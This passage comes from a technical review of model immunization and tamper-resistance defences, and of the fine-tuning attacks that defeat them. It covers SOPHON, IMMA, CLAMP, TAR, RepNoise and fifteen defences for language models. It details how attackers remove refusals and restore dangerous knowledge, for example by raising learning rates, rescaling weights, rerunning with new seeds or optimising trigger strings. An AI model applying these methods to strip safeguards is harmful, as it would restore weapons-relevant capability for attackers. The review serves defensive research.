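JailNTL succeeds because the protected model still has the forbidden skill. A network that must recognise cats in CIFAR-10 but not in STL has to keep its knowledge of cats, so the protection can only make the use of that knowledge depend on how a picture looks. TransNTL and source-free adaptation also benefit from this. A developer who wants to forbid a different task, with different classes, is less exposed to these attacks. For example, disguising a photo of a person cannot make a classifier of garden tools predict that person's race.

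### Why the two sets of tests disagree

In the SOPHON designers' main test, plain NTL reached between 84% and 87% after full fine-tuning, while SOPHON stayed at about 15%. In NTLBench, plain NTL reached 17.6% and SOPHON 72.9%. SOPHON therefore resisted fine-tuning better than plain NTL in its designers' test but worse in NTLBench.

The contradiction is sharper for plain NTL than for SOPHON. Deng and colleagues had brought SOPHON to between 75.6% and 78.8% by fine-tuning for 50 epochs with Adam or Adadelta, so NTLBench's figure of 72.9% after up to 50 epochs is roughly in line with their longer runs. Unfortunately, the description of NTLBench's attacks gives no optimiser or learning rate, and the choice of optimiser made more difference than anything else in Deng and colleagues' tests.

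A longer attack can't be the reason, though. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, and NTLBench's data split gave the attacker at most 4,800. Over 50 epochs, the attacker therefore trained on at most 240,000 images, counting repeats. The designers' standard attack used a million, and their 50-epoch runs used 2.5 million. SOPHON failed in NTLBench after roughly a tenth of the training that broke it in the designers' tests.

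#### Plain NTL's apparent strength

The collapse of plain NTL in both domains suggests a failure of training. Plain NTL and CUTI-domain produce such large scores on restricted pictures that Hong, Shen and Liu plotted them on a logarithmic scale. When an attacker starts to fine-tune, each wrong answer given a high score produces a large correction, which the large weights behind those scores magnify as it passes back through the network. A few such steps could ruin the features. VGG-13 without batch normalisation would be especially vulnerable, since nothing in it brings the signals back to a normal size. Plain NTL fine-tuned easily on the designers' CAFormer, a newer kind of network with normalisation built in.

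SOPHON's replacement losses converge, so minimising them doesn't push the model towards very large scores. Deng and colleagues designed them to make the defender's training more stable, but that stability may also have helped the attacker. This is an inference that neither team tested, and it doesn't fit every case. CUPI-domain raises the restricted loss in much the same way as CUTI-domain, but it reached 58.4% after fine-tuning.

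#### The quality of the SOPHON model under test

NTLBench tested a poor example of SOPHON. Before any attack, its model scored 69.5% in the original domain and 24.8% in the restricted one, whereas the model trained by SOPHON's designers scored 96.2% and 10.0%. The benchmark's version therefore failed the designers' requirements before the attacks started. Its quick recovery on original data also suggests that its training stopped too early or used the wrong settings.

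The training budget is a likely cause. Hong and colleagues gave every method up to 50 epochs on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, whereas SOPHON's designers used three much larger cards to simulate 2,400 attacks. Hong and colleagues remark that SOPHON needs an extremely high number of training epochs, so it is doubtful that 50 were enough. The number of simulated attacks per epoch is not on record.

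The tuning may also have hurt SOPHON's results. For each method, the researchers tried five values around the original settings and kept the one that scored best before any attack. That suits the other four methods, which aim only at behaviour on release. SOPHON accepts somewhat worse behaviour on release in exchange for resistance to fine-tuning, so this search could favour settings that weaken that resistance.

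These points only partly excuse SOPHON's weak result. A developer who adopts the method will also have a new network, a limited budget and no way to try every attack in advance. If competent researchers with the published code, a modest search and an ordinary budget produced a model this weak, other developers may well produce one too.

#### Shared labels and the choice of network

The tasks also differed. The SOPHON paper protected a classifier of ten ImageNet classes, such as churches and parachutes, against being fine-tuned to recognise the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Before fine-tuning, an unprotected model scored 9.3% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. In NTLBench, the original and restricted domains share the same classes, and an unprotected model already scores 65.7% in the restricted domain.

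SOPHON's two goals conflict when the domains share classes, because each repair step teaches the model to recognise the same objects that the suppression step was meant to stop it recognising. This could explain both the 18.7-point loss in the original domain and the 24.8% left in the restricted one. The survey lists SOPHON as a method for domains with different labels and the other four as methods for shared labels. NTLBench therefore tested SOPHON outside the setting in which its designers had shown it to work, and the other four within theirs.

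The shared label sets probably don't explain everything, however. On the digit datasets, which also share their classes, SOPHON reached 95.2% in the original domain and 9.9% in the restricted one. The two goals were compatible on these datasets, although the published attacks don't show whether that better model would have resisted fine-tuning.

The network probably matters less. Of the five classifiers that the designers protected, a VGG network resisted their standard attack least, but it still reached only 18.0% after 20 epochs, far below 72.9%. The benchmark's VGG lacks batch normalisation, which may have made SOPHON harder to train and so contributed to the poor starting point.

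It isn't possible to tell how much each of these causes contributed to the 72.9%, because almost everything changed at once. One useful experiment would be to train CAFormer with the designers' published recipe, confirm that the model starts at about 96% and 10%, and then apply NTLBench's attacks to it. Another would be to give the VGG-13 model several times more SOPHON training and see whether the 72.9% falls. The benchmark's software supports several other kinds of network, so neither experiment would need much new code.

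### The comparisons that are missing

NTLBench reports the ordinary model's accuracy only before fine-tuning. The attack results include neither an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same restricted pictures nor a network trained on them from scratch. Both are needed to work out how much of the pretraining advantage SOPHON removed, which is the measure Deng and colleagues set for themselves.

SOPHON's protection was probably not enough. In the designers' tests, a CAFormer trained from scratch reached 62.7% on CIFAR-10 and 46.3% on STL, and NTLBench's attackers had much less data. A VGG-13 trained from scratch on a tenth of the pictures would probably finish well below the 72.9% reached by fine-tuning the protected model, which would mean that the protected weights still gave the attacker a real advantage. An unprotected VGG-13 might reach 75% or 85% after the same fine-tuning, so SOPHON may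 have lowered the attacker's accuracy by only about 2 points or by about 12.

The missing runs might reverse the apparent success against plain NTL and CUTI-domain. Their best results under labelled fine-tuning, 37.8% and 15.9%, are low enough that training from scratch could easily beat them. If it did, the two methods would have passed the designers' test on this network, and an attacker with labels would ignore the released weights.

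## Tests with attackers the defence did not anticipate

NTLBench changed too many things at once to show why SOPHON failed, and it lacked results for an unprotected model after the same fine-tuning. Li and colleagues avoided both problems when they tested four other immunization methods. They began with an attack each defence was built to resist, changed one thing about it at a time, and ran every attack on an unprotected model too. They wanted to know whether immunization blocks harmful fine-tuning itself or only the kind the defender simulated.

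### The four defences

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) is designed to stop people from fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to copy an artist's style. It starts from a model already trained to forget the style. In each round, it simulates an attacker taking one fine-tuning step, then adjusts the layers that connect the caption to the picture to raise the attacker's loss.

Making a model forget an object doesn't by itself stop fine-tuning from bringing it back. In Zheng and Yeh's tests with everyday objects, three epochs of LoRA raised the share of pictures that showed the forgotten object from 1.3% to 45.5%. With IMMA, the share after LoRA was 2.2%, though the model also got worse at drawing other objects.

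In *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, Zheng and Yeh (2024) extend the idea to several styles or objects at once with a method called MIMA. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each style or object for a single step, merge the copies, and then move the starting weights in the direction that raises the merged model's loss.

CLAMP, introduced in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, 2026), is meant for attackers who train for a long time. It shapes the weights so that each harmful update is smaller than the last. If every update were 0.9 times the size of the one before, even endless training would move the weights no further than ten times the size of the first update. This bound extends beyond the steps the defender simulated.

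CONDNUM is the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues. It protects an image classifier by slowing down an attacker who trains only a new last layer.

Li and colleagues used the designers' own code or released models, so they were less likely than NTLBench to test a badly built defence. Li's co-author Chris Thomas also helped design CLAMP.

Zheng and Yeh had already tried some variations on their own defence. They protected models against DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the network on a few pictures of a subject, and then attacked them with Textual Inversion, which learns a new word for the subject without changing the network. Judging by sample pictures, protection against either method carried over to the other. But protection against DreamBooth was inconsistent even when the defender had simulated it. For two of the ten test objects, the immunized model learned the object better than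 the unprotected one.

### Measuring how much protection is left

Li and colleagues used a measure from the IMMA paper, the similarity gap ratio (SGR):

SGR = 100 × (U_unprotected − U_immunized) / U_unprotected

U measures how well the attacker's model performs the forbidden task after fine-tuning. For an artist's style, it is the similarity between the model's pictures and a set of reference pictures. If the attacker reaches a similarity of 0.60 with the unprotected model and 0.48 with the immunized one, the SGR is 20. If the immunized model reaches 0.63, the SGR is −5, and the attacker gets a better result from the immunized model than from the unprotected one.

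For styles, the SGR is an average over three automatic measures of similarity, which can differ considerably. For Van Gogh's style under IMMA, the three values are 3.6, 21.4 and 27.9, which average 17.6. An SGR of 100 isn't a realistic target because even unrelated pictures have some similarity. In Li and colleagues' sample pictures, the style is already visibly missing at an SGR of about 20.

In the IMMA and MIMA tests, the unprotected model has also been trained to forget the style, so the SGR measures only what immunization adds. The SGR also includes no comparison with training from scratch. This omission matters less here than for SOPHON's classifiers because nobody could train an image generator from scratch on 20 pictures, so the attacker's real alternative is a different open model.

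### Different training data

In the plain attack, which follows the methods' original tests, the attacker fine-tunes Stable Diffusion with LoRA on 20 pictures in the style of one artist. Each caption names the artist. Li and colleagues then varied the attack for five artists. These are the average SGRs, calculated from their results for each artist:

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
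| Nothing (plain attack) | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Pictures from another generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions without the artist's name | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Random pixel noise | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Targeted pixel changes | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| New pictures, new captions and targeted pixel changes | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate three times higher | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Attention weights rescaled by 3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
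| Attention weights rescaled by 10 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Every change reduced the average protection, including changes that need no technical skill. Describing a style in the caption instead of naming the artist cut IMMA's SGR by more than half. Li and colleagues found from the weights that immunization had amplified the model's internal response to the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times, to other artists' names 11 to 15 times, and to random directions hardly at all. This suggests that much of the protection depended on the name, so a caption that leaves out the name avoids it. CLAMP lost only about a fifth of its SGR to the same change.

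The targeted pixel changes are too small to alter what a picture shows. The attacker computes them from the immunized model's gradients so that the pictures give a stronger training signal. Li and colleagues compared them with random noise of the same maximum size. The targeted changes left a lower SGR for all five artists under both defences, but noise alone accounted for about half of the average reduction. Even cropping the pictures lowered the SGR for Kilian Eng, the one artist they tried it on, from 21.8 to 14.7 under IMMA and from 21.5 to 15.6 under CLAMP.

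When the attack combined new pictures, new captions and targeted pixel changes, IMMA's SGR for the artist Kelly McKernan fell from 23.57 to −1.53. That is within one standard deviation (1.57) of zero, so the immunized model was probably about as easy to fine-tune as the unprotected one, rather than easier. For the other four artists, the SGR was between 6 and 13.

CLAMP did much better on the same artist, keeping an SGR of 31.92 out of 37.18. But rescaling the attention weights by 10 reduced its SGR for McKernan's style to 16.91, and the higher learning rate reduced it to 23.76.

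The evidence for the combined attack is limited because Li and colleagues report only the ratio, which can fall if the unprotected model gets worse. That could have happened here, because the new pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL while the reference pictures came from the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, sample pictures for two artists do show the style coming back. Separate tests of targeted pixel changes also support the result, with the immunized model's similarity rising in 28 of 30 comparisons.

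The choice of pictures also makes the attack somewhat artificial, because someone who can produce 20 pictures in an artist's style with Stable Diffusion XL already has a model that imitates the artist. The experiment shows that the protection depends on where the training pictures come from, which would also matter to an attacker who had collected real paintings.

### A higher learning rate

Raising the learning rate tenfold, which means changing a single number, was more effective on average than all the data changes combined. IMMA's average SGR fell to 3.5 and CLAMP's to 9.2. The attacker clearly gained here, since the average similarity reached by the immunized models rose by 0.10 under IMMA and 0.13 under CLAMP, while that of the unprotected models fell by 0.01.

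MIMA did worst. Li and colleagues tested it on four groups of two or three artists, and its mean SGR fell from 20.77 to −5.30 when only the learning rate changed. The immunized model ended up closer to the reference pictures than the unprotected one for every artist in every group. They don't explain why the immunized weights became the better starting point. Perhaps MIMA's training partly undid the forgetting that came before it. (Changing only the captions brought the mean down to 8.20, which is a large loss but not a reversal.)

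Li and colleagues suggest that larger steps carry the model out of the region where immunization suppresses learning. CLAMP's bound shows how this could happen. If each step is smaller than the last by a fixed ratio, the total distance is proportional to the size of the first step, so an attacker whose first step is ten times longer can move the model ten times further. In a real network the ratio would also change with the learning rate, though not necessarily in the defender's favour.

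The width of LoRA's thin matrices had less effect. Widening them from 4 to 32 gives the attacker more directions in which to change the model. For McKernan, this lowered the SGR from 23.57 to 13.17 under IMMA and from 37.18 to 29.69 under CLAMP. Doubling the width to 8 made almost no difference to CLAMP.

### The same model written with different weights

Before training, an attacker can also rescale the attention layers without changing the model's outputs. Rescaling by 10 reduced the SGR for all five artists under both defences. For Thomas Kinkade, the SGR fell from 30.52 to 7.01 under CLAMP and from 18.43 to 4.81 under IMMA.

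The protection must therefore depend partly on how the weights implement the model's function. Rescaling by 10 gives the same LoRA correction ten times the effect through some matrices and a tenth of the effect through others. Where the effect is larger, this is much like raising the learning rate, so the two results may have the same cause.

Again, most of the change came from the immunized model. Its similarity rose by an average of 0.05 under IMMA and 0.09 under CLAMP, while the unprotected model's similarity fell by 0.02.

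### Classifiers

For classifiers, the attacker freezes a ResNet-18 and trains a new last layer for 50 epochs. The SGR compares accuracies, averaged over five points during training. Li and colleagues tested CONDNUM on four tasks and varied the attack in two ways. They also varied the defence, by building it with computer-generated pictures instead of real ones, since a defender may not have the attacker's kind of data. The table gives CONDNUM's SGR:

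| Forbidden task | Plain attack | Adam optimiser | Targeted pixel changes | Defence built on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 21.0 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 6.7 |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | not tested |
| Flower species (Flowers-102) | 5.6 | 0.9 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| Vehicles in web photos (VMMRdb) | 35.6 | 10.1 | 26.6 | 6.5 |

CONDNUM offered little protection for dishes and flowers even under the plain attack. By the last epoch, the immunized model was as accurate on flowers as the unprotected one (78.7% against 78.1%). Its SGR of 5.6 came entirely from slower learning in earlier epochs. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' argument that a high condition number does not by itself ensure that harmful fine-tuning is slow.

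The result that held up best was CONDNUM's on vehicles in web photos, where it kept an SGR of 26.55 against targeted pixel changes. CONDNUM compresses the network's features into fewer directions, which leaves the last layer less to use, and the pixel changes spread the features out again. They more than reversed the compression for car models but undid only about half of it for the web photos, so more protection remained there.

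Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, a much simpler change, weakened the defence more on the same photos, leaving an SGR of only 10.1. On all four tasks, an attacker who used Adam on the immunized model got a higher accuracy than one who used plain gradient descent on the unprotected model (15.6% against 11.7% for the web photos). Part of CONDNUM's apparent success was therefore due to a weak attack.

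Building the defence on pictures generated from class names also removed most of the protection, even though the attacker did nothing new. This may be the classifier result that matters most in practice, because the defender never knows exactly which pictures the attacker will use, and generated ones are an obvious substitute.

CLAMP started with more protection on some of these tasks. Targeted pixel changes reduced its SGR from 38.1 to 17.0 for car models and from 20.6 to 4.8 for flowers. A tenfold increase in learning rate reduced it slightly less, to 23.2 and 6.9. On the web photos, CLAMP's SGR under the pixel attack was −8.8, but the unprotected model classified only about 6% of those photos correctly, so a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy produces that ratio.

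Random noise was a weaker attack here than for image generators. CONDNUM's SGR stayed between 4 and 6 on dishes and flowers, and CLAMP's rose slightly on flowers, from 20.6 to 22.3. The gains from targeted changes on these tasks therefore came from the targeting, not from disturbing the images.

### Language models

Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP on three small language models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. After plain fine-tuning on 238 harmful examples, the immunized models gave harmful answers to between 0.6% and 4.8% of new requests. When the researchers added a short text string, optimised using the immunized model's gradients, to each request in the training data, the harmful rate rose to between 60% and 82%. The best of many random strings produced a rate at least 45 percentage points lower than the optimised string in every case.

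CLAMP contributed less than the low starting rates suggest. For one model, the published ratio implies that plain fine-tuning made even the unprotected version harmful only about 6% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the immunized one. With the optimised string, the rates were 57.8% and 59.8%, so CLAMP showed no protective effect against the stronger attack.

### Defenders who prepare for the change

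If immunization fails because the real attacker differs from the simulated one, a defender could simulate a wider range of attackers. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences for language models and found that each relied on a limited model of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack. Li and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting, meaning a defence learns to stop the particular attacker it trained against. They tried two ways of preparing for a different attacker, but neither restored the protection.

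The first was to build IMMA with five captions per artist instead of one. When the attacker left out the artist's name, the average SGR was 8.8, no better than the 9.1 with a single caption. But all five captions contained the artist's name, as in "A painting by Van Gogh", so they varied only the wording around it. Training on descriptions of the style would have been a fairer test of whether preparation works.

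In the second attempt, the attacker used three times the original learning rate, and the defender rebuilt IMMA and CLAMP with the same rate in the simulation. IMMA's average SGR was 6.0, compared with 6.8 when the defender had not prepared for the higher rate. CLAMP's average was 14.7, compared with 20.6, and it was lower for all five artists, so the preparation, if anything, made CLAMP worse.

Overfitting to the learning rate alone does not easily explain this second result, because the simulated and real rates were the same here. A higher rate may make the attack too strong for these defences to stop, even when they are trained against that rate. The length of training also differed, since IMMA's simulated attacker takes one step per round and the real one trained for up to 50 epochs. The defences may also have needed other settings adjusted to suit the new rate, which was the only setting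 Li and colleagues changed.

### What carries over to SOPHON

Li and colleagues cite SOPHON but did not test it, so none of these figures measure its protection. In its designers' tests on CIFAR-10, SOPHON's main result, with Momentum, corresponds to an SGR of 82, and its result with Adam after 20 epochs corresponds to an SGR of 44. Even after this large drop, its SGR was higher than any of the four methods achieved in most of the plain attacks on pictures.

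The learning-rate results carry over least directly to SOPHON, because its simulation already samples several learning rates and batch sizes, so an attacker who picks a higher rate is not necessarily doing anything new. However, including a setting in the simulation doesn't guarantee protection against it, as Deng and colleagues found with Adam. Likewise, IMMA and CLAMP stayed weak after the defender had matched the attacker's learning rate.

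SOPHON's sampling does not vary the source of the data, and the SOPHON paper does not test an attacker whose pictures come from a different source. The closest available evidence is CONDNUM's failure with generated pictures, which also concerns an image classifier. It suggests that the source of the defender's pictures could matter a lot. But CONDNUM only slows the training of a last layer, while SOPHON damages features throughout the network, and that damage might carry over better to new pictures. The caption results have no equivalent for SOPHON, because its models take no text.

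SOPHON also does not simulate an attacker who rescales the weights before training. An attacker could rescale the weights in CAFormer's attention layers. Li and colleagues showed that such rescaling helps an attacker who trains with LoRA, which SOPHON does not simulate either. Whether it would help an attacker who trains all of CAFormer's weights is an open question.

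## Tests of protected language models under longer training

An attacker may be able to overcome a model's protection by training for longer, without changing the data, the settings or the starting weights. This worked against SOPHON when the optimiser was Adam or Adadelta. Most of the other evidence on longer training comes from language models, where the restricted domain is usually harmful assistance, such as help with planning a crime or making a weapon.

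### Suppressing behaviour and suppressing capability

SOPHON's main tests measured whether it could stop a classifier from learning something new. Language models pose a different problem because they pick up harmful knowledge from their training text. Developers usually then train them to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves the capability in place, so an attacker only needs to stop the model refusing.

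Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two small chat models on purely harmless examples, in a way meant to weaken their safety training. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 74% to 6% for a Llama model and from 100% to 22% for a Qwen model. Because the examples were harmless, any harmful knowledge in the new answers must have been in the models already. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised the success rate of harmful requests to protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any fine-tuning.

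The alternative is unlearning, which suppresses the capability itself by training the model to lose a body of knowledge, such as dangerous biology. If it works, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. But it is hard to check whether it has worked, since a model can do badly on a test either because the knowledge is gone or because the test fails to bring it out.

As with image generators, few attackers could train a large language model from scratch, so the most informative comparison is between the protected model and an unprotected copy under the same attack.

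### Simulated attacks on a language model

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a method developed at about the same time as SOPHON. Like SOPHON, TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks and uses the same first-order shortcut. An extra term in its objective keeps the model's general ability and its internal signals on harmless text close to what they were. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 150 times as many weights as SOPHON's largest classifier.

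TAR starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. Unlearning alone lowered the model's score on dangerous biology to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning then raised it to an average of 61.6%. TAR's simulated attacks therefore make the protection last.

The choice of loss mattered, as it had for SOPHON. When the defender tried to raise the attacker's ordinary loss, with a cap to prevent divergence, the model learned to make that loss very high at the start of each simulated attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. A loss that rewarded the model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible words, much like SOPHON's uniform loss, eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

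Tamirisa and colleagues tested knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers. They ran up to 26 different attacks, normally of 500 steps, against protection built with simulated attacks of 64 steps. These are the average scores in per cent:

| Subject | Unprotected model | Best rival method, after attack | TAR, at release | TAR, after attack |
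|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR resisted attacks far better than rival defences, though it lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When TAR withstood an attack, the attack also left the model poor at other subjects. Individual attacks can succeed even when the average result is good, and TAR was weak against some, including LoRA fine-tuning.

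In one experiment, lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 made the protection last longer. In another, adding a kind of attack that had broken earlier versions reduced the score after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. Preparing for a known attack can therefore help, although it did not help IMMA or CLAMP against a higher learning rate.

TAR was much weaker at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, they had succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4% against 14.7%). The weaker protection fits the difference between behaviour and capability, but the two TAR versions also used different losses and amounts of training, so the comparison isn't clean.

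### SOPHON on a language model

Tamirisa and colleagues also tried SOPHON on Llama-3-8B. They adapted it to predict text, keeping its alternation between suppression and repair and its inverse cross-entropy loss. Despite heavy tuning, they could not get a usable model. The resulting models scored between 23% and 27% on general knowledge, about what guessing would give, whereas the TAR models scored between 55% and 61%.

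After fine-tuning, the adapted SOPHON models scored only 26% to 30% on the dangerous subjects, but they had shown almost no knowledge of any subject beforehand. Because they had already failed SOPHON's intactness requirement, these scores don't show whether a working SOPHON language model would resist fine-tuning.

The test is also weak evidence that SOPHON can't work on language models at all. It comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and it covered only one base model. As described, it used only SOPHON's inverse loss, although the uniform loss is closer to the one that worked for TAR. SOPHON also needed a very different balance between suppression and repair for its image generator than for its classifiers, and a language model may need another. Neither of the two later durability studies described below tested SOPHON.

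### When the same attack gives different results

TAR's first reported results looked stronger than the ones above. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal signals for harmful text towards random noise. Its co-authors included Peter Henderson, who had led the work on self-destructing models.

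The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the released model and code with the same settings, but shuffled the training examples, which the original code did not do. They ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

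Repeating attacks with different random seeds also broke TAR, since an attacker needs only one run to succeed. In the original report, two of three attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45% on the biology questions. With five seeds each, all three attacks exceeded 60% at least once.

Replacing the designers' training program with a widely used one also made the attacks on both defences more reliable. Some attacks on TAR had failed because the gradients exploded in the first few steps. A different learning-rate schedule avoided this and made these attacks succeed consistently. In those cases, TAR had apparently protected the model by making the start of training unstable, and attackers often adjust their settings when training becomes unstable.

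Some of the biology knowledge in TAR's first released model was accessible without any fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% on the standard test, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in its usual chat format and had people or another model read its written answers.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to biology text that had got into the data meant to preserve ordinary skills. The problem disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained the model. They also found that a software fault had made the test attacks reuse data orderings from the defence's training. With the fault fixed, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied between runs after that. They reduced their claim of resistance from up to 5,000 steps to hundreds.

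Protection had serious side effects in both versions of the model. The retrained version was worse on harmless biology questions, often giving nonsensical answers to ones such as "What is microbiology?" Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.4% before protection to 1.5% for the first version and 4.8% for the retrained one. Removing one dangerous capability also weakened both versions' refusals of other kinds of harmful requests. On one test, the harmful response rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% for the first version and 18.8% for the retrained one.

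Qi and colleagues recommend that designers specify which attackers a defence can withstand, as safe ratings do. For example, a safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Designers could make a similarly limited claim, such as that a defence withstands 500 training steps of listed attacks, and others could check it.

### Fifteen defences with a common weakness

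The October 2026 version of the study by Zloczower and colleagues is the most direct test of longer training. They sort fifteen defences for language models into two broad strategies. Anchoring is meant to keep the model near its safe behaviour, while self-destruction is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.

All fifteen defences assume a limited attacker, but in different ways. Some train the model to withstand changes up to a fixed size. Others scramble its internal representations of harmful text, simulate a short attack, or make the model lose ordinary skills as it learns harmful ones. In each case, the defender's training creates the protection, but nothing maintains it after release. An attacker who keeps training can move the model out of the region where the protection holds.

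The fifteen methods include TAR and the method of Henderson and colleagues, both in the group that simulates a short attack. SOPHON is not among the fifteen, but it belongs in that group because it simulates 50 steps and has no way to enforce its protection after them.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences:

- Vaccine disturbs the model's internal signals during safety training, so that it learns to stay safe when fine-tuning shifts them.
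- VAA runs a trial harmful fine-tuning to find which safety lessons the model forgets, then gives those lessons more weight while training the model to withstand small changes to its weights.
- SAM-unlearning makes the model unlearn harmful answers in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights should not bring them back.
- Booster simulates one harmful training step and adjusts the model so that the step teaches it as little as possible.
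- CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error word, so that a successful attacker should get a useless model.
- SDD trains the model to answer harmful questions with good answers to unrelated ones, so that later harmful fine-tuning should damage its ability to follow instructions.

The tested defences do not include SOPHON. The most similar ones, Booster and CTRAP, each simulate a single attack step. TAR's experiments with simulations of different lengths suggest that simulating 50 or 64 steps would delay an attack for longer, so these results may understate what SOPHON's approach can do.

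### Three epochs of the same attack

The researchers applied the six defences to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then fine-tuned each protected model with LoRA on harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They attacked the unprotected models in the same way. At 21 points in each run, the model answered 1,000 new harmful requests, and an automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was for the harmful purpose. The researchers measured general capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

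In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 but was as small as 0.022, so some defences failed badly, while in at least one run the model hardly changed. An increase doesn't show that a defence was useless, because the unprotected model might have become even more harmful.

Llama-3.1 gives the clearest comparison with an unprotected model. At the highest learning rate, its six protected versions ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, only slightly below the unprotected model's 0.528.

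Results on the other models were more varied. These are four runs at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Llama-2 protected with Vaccine had the worst outcome for a defender, because its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its general ability also improved.

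VAA on Zephyr is the exception, with harmfulness never rising above 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. But the protected model started with a capability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected one, which is a large loss for a model meant for public use. A weaker model may also score lower on harmfulness because its answers are less useful, though that probably isn't the whole explanation, since Vaccine's Llama-2 model started with about the same capability and still became harmful.

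In other runs, the attacker recovered harmful behaviour, but the model lost general capability. VAA on Qwen3 reached a harmfulness of 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while capability dropped to about the level of guessing. An attacker would gain little from the final model, but could stop earlier and keep a more harmful version. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse, but on Zephyr capability fell by only 0.073 while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

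Most of the defences failed in fewer than three epochs. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about as much training as in the unprotected model. The study therefore found that the defences gave no lasting protection and, in many cases, caused little delay.

Each run used one random seed, and every attack used the same collection of examples. Zloczower and colleagues built the protected models themselves, mostly from the designers' code, and had to adapt SAM-unlearning from removing knowledge to preserving safe behaviour. They chose the settings for four of the defences partly with the same 600 questions that later measured capability. These limitations could not easily explain why six different defences all converged with the unprotected model on Llama-3.1. The limitations matter more for VAA's success on Zephyr, which could depend on the seed or fail if training continued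 to a fourth or tenth epoch.

### Why one model is not enough

VAA kept harmfulness low on Zephyr, lost much of its capability on Qwen3 and made almost no difference on Llama-3.1. Testing on Zephyr alone could have made VAA look successful.

Li, Liu and colleagues found similar variation when they ran the same tests on models with one to four billion weights. They tried Vaccine and RepNoise against an attack that edits the weights directly to plant a hidden trigger, which neither defence was designed to resist. When the models judged film reviews, Vaccine lowered the trigger's success rate from 10.9% to 3.6% on a Qwen model but raised it from 20.7% to 40.0% on the smallest Llama model. RepNoise lowered the rate on both models, but made no difference on a Llama model that sorted news stories.

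The fine-tuning tests covered defences that work during training. Lisa alternates between training on the user's task and training for safety, while SaLoRA keeps LoRA's updates away from the directions that matter most for safety. When the training data included harmful examples, Lisa cut the share of harmful answers from 89.0% to 78.5% on a Llama chat model and from 90.0% to 77.5% on a Qwen model. In a separate test, SaLoRA cut the success rate of harmful requests from 96% to 84% on the Llama model and from 94% to 88% on the Qwen model.

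Lisa and SaLoRA can't replace SOPHON, because whoever runs the fine-tuning has to use them. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could do so, but an attacker with a downloaded copy would leave them out. The differences between models are still a reason for caution about SOPHON, which has never produced a working language model whose protection could be measured.

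## Later designs and what protection costs legitimate users

Deng and colleagues judged SOPHON's effect on legitimate users by the protected model's accuracy in the original domain, which was 96.2% in their main test. That covers people who use the model without fine-tuning it, but the SOPHON paper reports no test of a legitimate user fine-tuning the protected model for a new, permitted task.

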